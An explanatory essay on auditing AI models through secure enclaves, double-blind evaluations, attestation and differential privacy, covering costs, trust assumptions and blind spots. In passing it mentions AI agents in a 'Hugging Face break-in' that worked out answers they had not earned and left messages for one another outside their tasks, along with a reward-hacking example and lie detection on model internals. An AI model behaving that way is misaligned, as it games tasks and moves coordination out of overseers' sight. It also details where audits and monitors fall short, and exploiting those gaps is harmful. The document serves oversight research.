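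EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, ran a similar test on training data with OpenMined. An outside evaluator searched more than 200,000 private documents for three biological agents, chosen as fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, using keywords weighted by how unusual they were. EleutherAI inspected the results and gave the evaluator only a summary. Because the researchers already knew which documents were relevant, they could calculate the search's precision (the share of returned documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that were returned).

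Dividing recall by precision gives the number of documents returned for each relevant document in the data:

| Search term | Precision | Recall | Documents returned per relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 | 2.7 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.11 | 0.60 | 5.5 |

An auditor who received only the count for "RSV" would have overestimated the amount of relevant material more than fivefold. The count for "subtilis" would have been about right, but only because the search wrongly flagged about as many documents as it missed. In a real audit nobody would know which documents were relevant, so the evaluator would have to measure the search's accuracy on other data first, and the accuracy might be different on the developer's data.

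On closer inspection, many of the missed documents were about products and laboratory reagents. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could release small samples of text so that an evaluator can notice such patterns and improve the search. That would help, but it would show the evaluator some of the raw data. EleutherAI also says that future versions need to give evaluators better assurance that the search ran as specified and on the promised data.

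### Keeping the exam questions secret

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. A test loses much of its value if the developer can see the questions, because they may end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, which arises when each side needs information that the other wants to keep hidden. They compare it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software recognised official tests from details such as steering wheel position and speed, then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test, since it usually knows when one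 is taking place and controls the model throughout.

Most outside evaluators use the developer's own interface, so the developer could read every question. It may promise not to keep records, but the evaluator can't easily check.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They loaded GPT-2, which was already very old, and a biology test set of five rows from a public dataset into an enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute, and writing, reviewing and approving the code took the rest, even with everyone on the same call. The pilot showed that two organisations could jointly control a test, but it used public stand-ins for confidential material. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture,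 which a company would normally want to hide.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from an older generation. AVERI tested it with unpublished questions that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the model's responses either. AVERI staff decrypted and judged the responses to their own questions.

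The technical paper presents the pilot as a test of the method and doesn't report how Gemini scored. As a test of the method, the pilot was a clear advance on 2024 because both sides put confidential material into the enclave.

### What the protection costs

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using an enclave on ordinary processors, which are slow at running language models. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore multiplied the cost by 2.2, and using ordinary processors instead of a graphics chip multiplied it by another 22. The test ran at about two tokens a second, roughly a hundredth of the graphics chip's speed.

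Newer chips avoid most of this penalty. Trask and colleagues quote an overhead of less than 5% for an H100 enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that a well-tuned system on the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 runs almost as fast with the protection as without it.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. The Gemini pilot used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the hypothetical model's weights alone would fill ten of these chips. Enclaves working together also have to exchange data, and the 2024 pilot's researchers warn that the timing of those exchanges could reveal how a model is built.

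Legal agreements and code review are harder to speed up than the computing, and Trask, Messing and their co-authors say this human work is now the main bottleneck. They want a simple sign that an evaluation is secure, like the padlock in a web browser, so that participants don't have to check long lists of hashes themselves.

### Looking inside a model without taking its weights

Both double-blind pilots tested only what a model wrote. Access to a hidden layer greatly improved lie detection in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, so an auditor would often want to see a model's internal activity as well. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outsiders need such access to find hidden risks, and examines how to provide it securely.

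*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a later design, which it calls a glass-box evaluation. The model runs in an enclave, and a standard interface lets the auditor's code measure the model's internal activity without reading its weights. A final stage controls what leaves the enclave, to limit how much the results reveal about the model. For example, an auditor might load a lie detector that reads one hidden layer and receive only the share of answers it classified as lies. According to the abstract, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the evaluation interface still has to be built and tested.

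The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has tried part of this on a large model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank read internal activity from GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, so they have an interest in its success. The enclave slowed ordinary use of the model by about 7%, and by 33% when the software was also reading internal activity.

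Most of the difference comes from sending instructions to the graphics chip one at a time. Generating one token takes hundreds of operations, and the main processor normally records the sequence once and then has the graphics chip replay it. Code that copies out internal activity doesn't run during a replay, so the engineers had to turn the recording off. The enclave encrypts the traffic between the two processors, so many small messages add more overhead than one large one. McCann-Sayles and Verma think engineers could remove some of this overhead by turning off the recording only for the layers an auditor wants to read.

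The software, *vLLM-Lens*, has run on a model with a trillion parameters, but it supports only a small part of what researchers do with model internals. It reads and changes the residual stream, the set of numbers that each layer of a language model receives and updates. An auditor who needed a different technique would have to write more code and get it approved.

### Is it the model that people use?

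A test run in a secure enclave can give correct results for a model other than the one customers use. A developer could load a cautious version for the audit and sell a more obliging one. Customers might prefer the more obliging version, which would give the developer a commercial reason to do this.

Schnabl and colleagues propose a way to show that the model a company serves is the one that was audited. After the test, the enclave publishes a signed statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data. The company later serves the model from another enclave, which won't start if the model's hash doesn't match. Each customer can then get a signed confirmation that a particular answer came from the audited model. A customer who received a dangerous answer could show it to a regulator, along with the confirmation, as proof that the audit had missed something.

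This solves the problem only for companies that serve their models from enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for designing such a service, so at least one large developer has considered offering one, mainly to protect users' data and the model's weights. Developers also update their models often, and changing even one weight changes the hash, so each update would need another audit unless there were a rule for deciding which changes are too small to matter.

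The model tested in an enclave may also differ from the full model. In the prototype, the enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers tested a compressed version. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, and gave toxic answers slightly less often (2.4% against 2.6%). These differences are modest, but an auditor looking for rare failures couldn't assume that compression had left those failures unchanged.

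Even a perfect match covers only the model, and a company can change a product's behaviour with new instructions, different filters or access to more tools. Its staff may also use a version without safeguards that was never in the enclave.

### Who still has to be trusted?

An enclave lets an auditor rely on a chip maker instead of a developer, which is useful only if the chip maker is honest and competent. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, as long as the software is sound and the chip's secrets haven't leaked. The lowest layers of the software are closed source, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild them.

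Researchers have broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues list several kinds of attack, including side channels, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. An auditor could repeat a test in enclaves on chips from different makers and accept the result only if all the results match. This makes a false result less likely but increases the risk of a leak, because an attacker who breaks into any one of the enclaves gets the model and the questions.

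The Gemini pilot shows how difficult it is to separate the parties in practice. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator who feared that Google might read the questions therefore had to rely partly on Google's assurance that it couldn't. Google also found it too difficult to rewrite all its proprietary code using open-source components, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything that ran. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The paper acknowledges these gaps and says future work will address them, but the test's guarantees are weaker than "double-blind" implies.

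The next test would be much better if it ran on another company's cloud and an independent group checked the attestation. Google might then reasonably worry more about its weights, though the same technology is supposed to protect them.

### Noise that hides rare failures

Totals that look harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an auditor learns that 312 of a company's conversations mention a certain drug, and then that the number is 311 without one customer. The auditor now knows that one of that customer's conversations mentions the drug.

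Differential privacy is the standard protection against this. A program is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every possible answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε. The designers choose ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. For a simple count, the program adds random noise, typically about 1.4/ε in size. If ε is 0.1, the noise is about 14, so an auditor who saw 320 and then 305 could conclude very little about the customer.

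The same noise barely affects a large total. A count of 4,000 flagged incidents would still come out at about 4,000. But if a model helped only three people with a weapon, the auditor probably couldn't tell three from zero. Differential privacy limits the likelihood ratio, the measure of how strongly a figure counts as evidence. For *k* records, the ratio can be at most *e* to the power *k*ε. If the auditor starts with a 5% suspicion that there were *k* failures and otherwise believes there were none, the most that the noisy count could do is this:

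| Failures | Highest possible likelihood ratio at ε = 0.1 | Highest possible suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 6.6% |
| 30 | 20 | 51% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 99.9% |

Better software can't remove this conflict, because a guarantee that hides any single record also hides any single failure. Repeated questions make it worse, because the values of ε add up. A developer that allows a total of 1 can answer ten questions at 0.1 each or fifty at 0.02 each, but with fifty the typical noise rises to about 70.

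The designers also have to decide what counts as a record. If a record is one conversation, someone who had 40 conversations about a pathogen gets less protection than someone who had one. If a record is everything a person wrote, the program must add enough noise to hide all 40 conversations, and the auditor is even less likely to notice them.

Not every audit needs this noise. The transcripts in the reward-hacking example came from a model working on the developer's own tasks, so an exact count needn't expose any customer. The developer is concerned there about trade secrets, such as which tasks it used. Differential privacy is poorly suited to protecting them because it hides individual records while preserving general patterns, and a trade secret is often a general pattern. To protect trade secrets, the developer needs to review each question and limit how much each answer reveals.

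### Remote questions and on-site access

The most serious limitation of an enclave audit is that auditors can only answer the questions they think to ask. Bucknall and colleagues point out that searching a dataset for a known item can reveal a copyright violation, but that an open-ended search for harmful material probably requires more.

If an auditor of the Hugging Face break-in had asked an enclave how many agents submitted an answer they hadn't earned, the count would probably have been close to zero, because the agents never submitted the answers they had worked out. The investigators learned what had happened by reading transcripts, which also corrected their early belief that "PHASEONE" was a stage of the plan rather than an agent. An enclave query for references to that supposed stage would have returned an accurate count without exposing the mistake.

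Advocates can reply that an auditor could ask follow-up questions, or load a language model into the enclave to read thousands of transcripts and write a report. This would be closer to a real investigation, but the report would release much more information than a count. A count between zero and a million carries at most 20 bits, while a few pages of text can carry thousands of times as much. A developer would want to check the report for secrets before releasing it, so the auditor would again depend on the developer's judgement about what to remove.

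Beers and Toner argue that, with this technology, companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outsiders access. Software can also serve many researchers at once, while secure rooms and long legal agreements are hard to scale up. But they acknowledge that the owner could veto any question in the systems used so far, and suggest that legislators could require companies to allow important research. Trask and colleagues warned in 2020 that these tools will enforce a bad flow of information as readily as a good one. If the developer alone decides which questions to approve, an enclave can produce a set of answers that are true and signed but flattering. An auditor could reduce this risk by insisting on the right to publish the questions that the developer refused.

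A developer might object that secret tests make evaluators less effective. Anthropic once said it could have helped an outside group find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the group's methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but they would rather tell evaluators more about the model than tell developers more about the test. They also suggest accrediting evaluators, so that the public has some assurance about tests it can't see.

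Current auditing practice is well behind the technology for secure access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and that the European code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, attributes part of the problem to a lack of shared standards for managing security risks and proposes matching security measures to each type of access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

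An evaluator with on-site access can follow up on something odd, interview the engineers and discover that a whole set of transcripts is missing, but a non-disclosure agreement may keep the evaluator from publishing the evidence. An enclave runs only the agreed code, so it can't follow up on anomalies, but readers can check its answer without trusting the evaluator's memory or discretion. Either side can still refuse to run the code, but agreeing on it fixes the scope of the question, so the two sides are less likely to dispute what the company had promised, as Apollo and OpenAI did.

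It would make sense for investigators to use on-site access to decide what to measure, and then to repeat the measurements in enclaves. After the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the investigators could have written a program to count agents that leave messages for one another outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI could run it in an enclave every month, on transcripts whose hashes it had already published, and release the count. A rise would be a reason to invite the investigators back. If the count stayed at zero, outsiders would know that this behaviour had probably not returned in a form the program recognised, but they would still need people to look for new behaviours.
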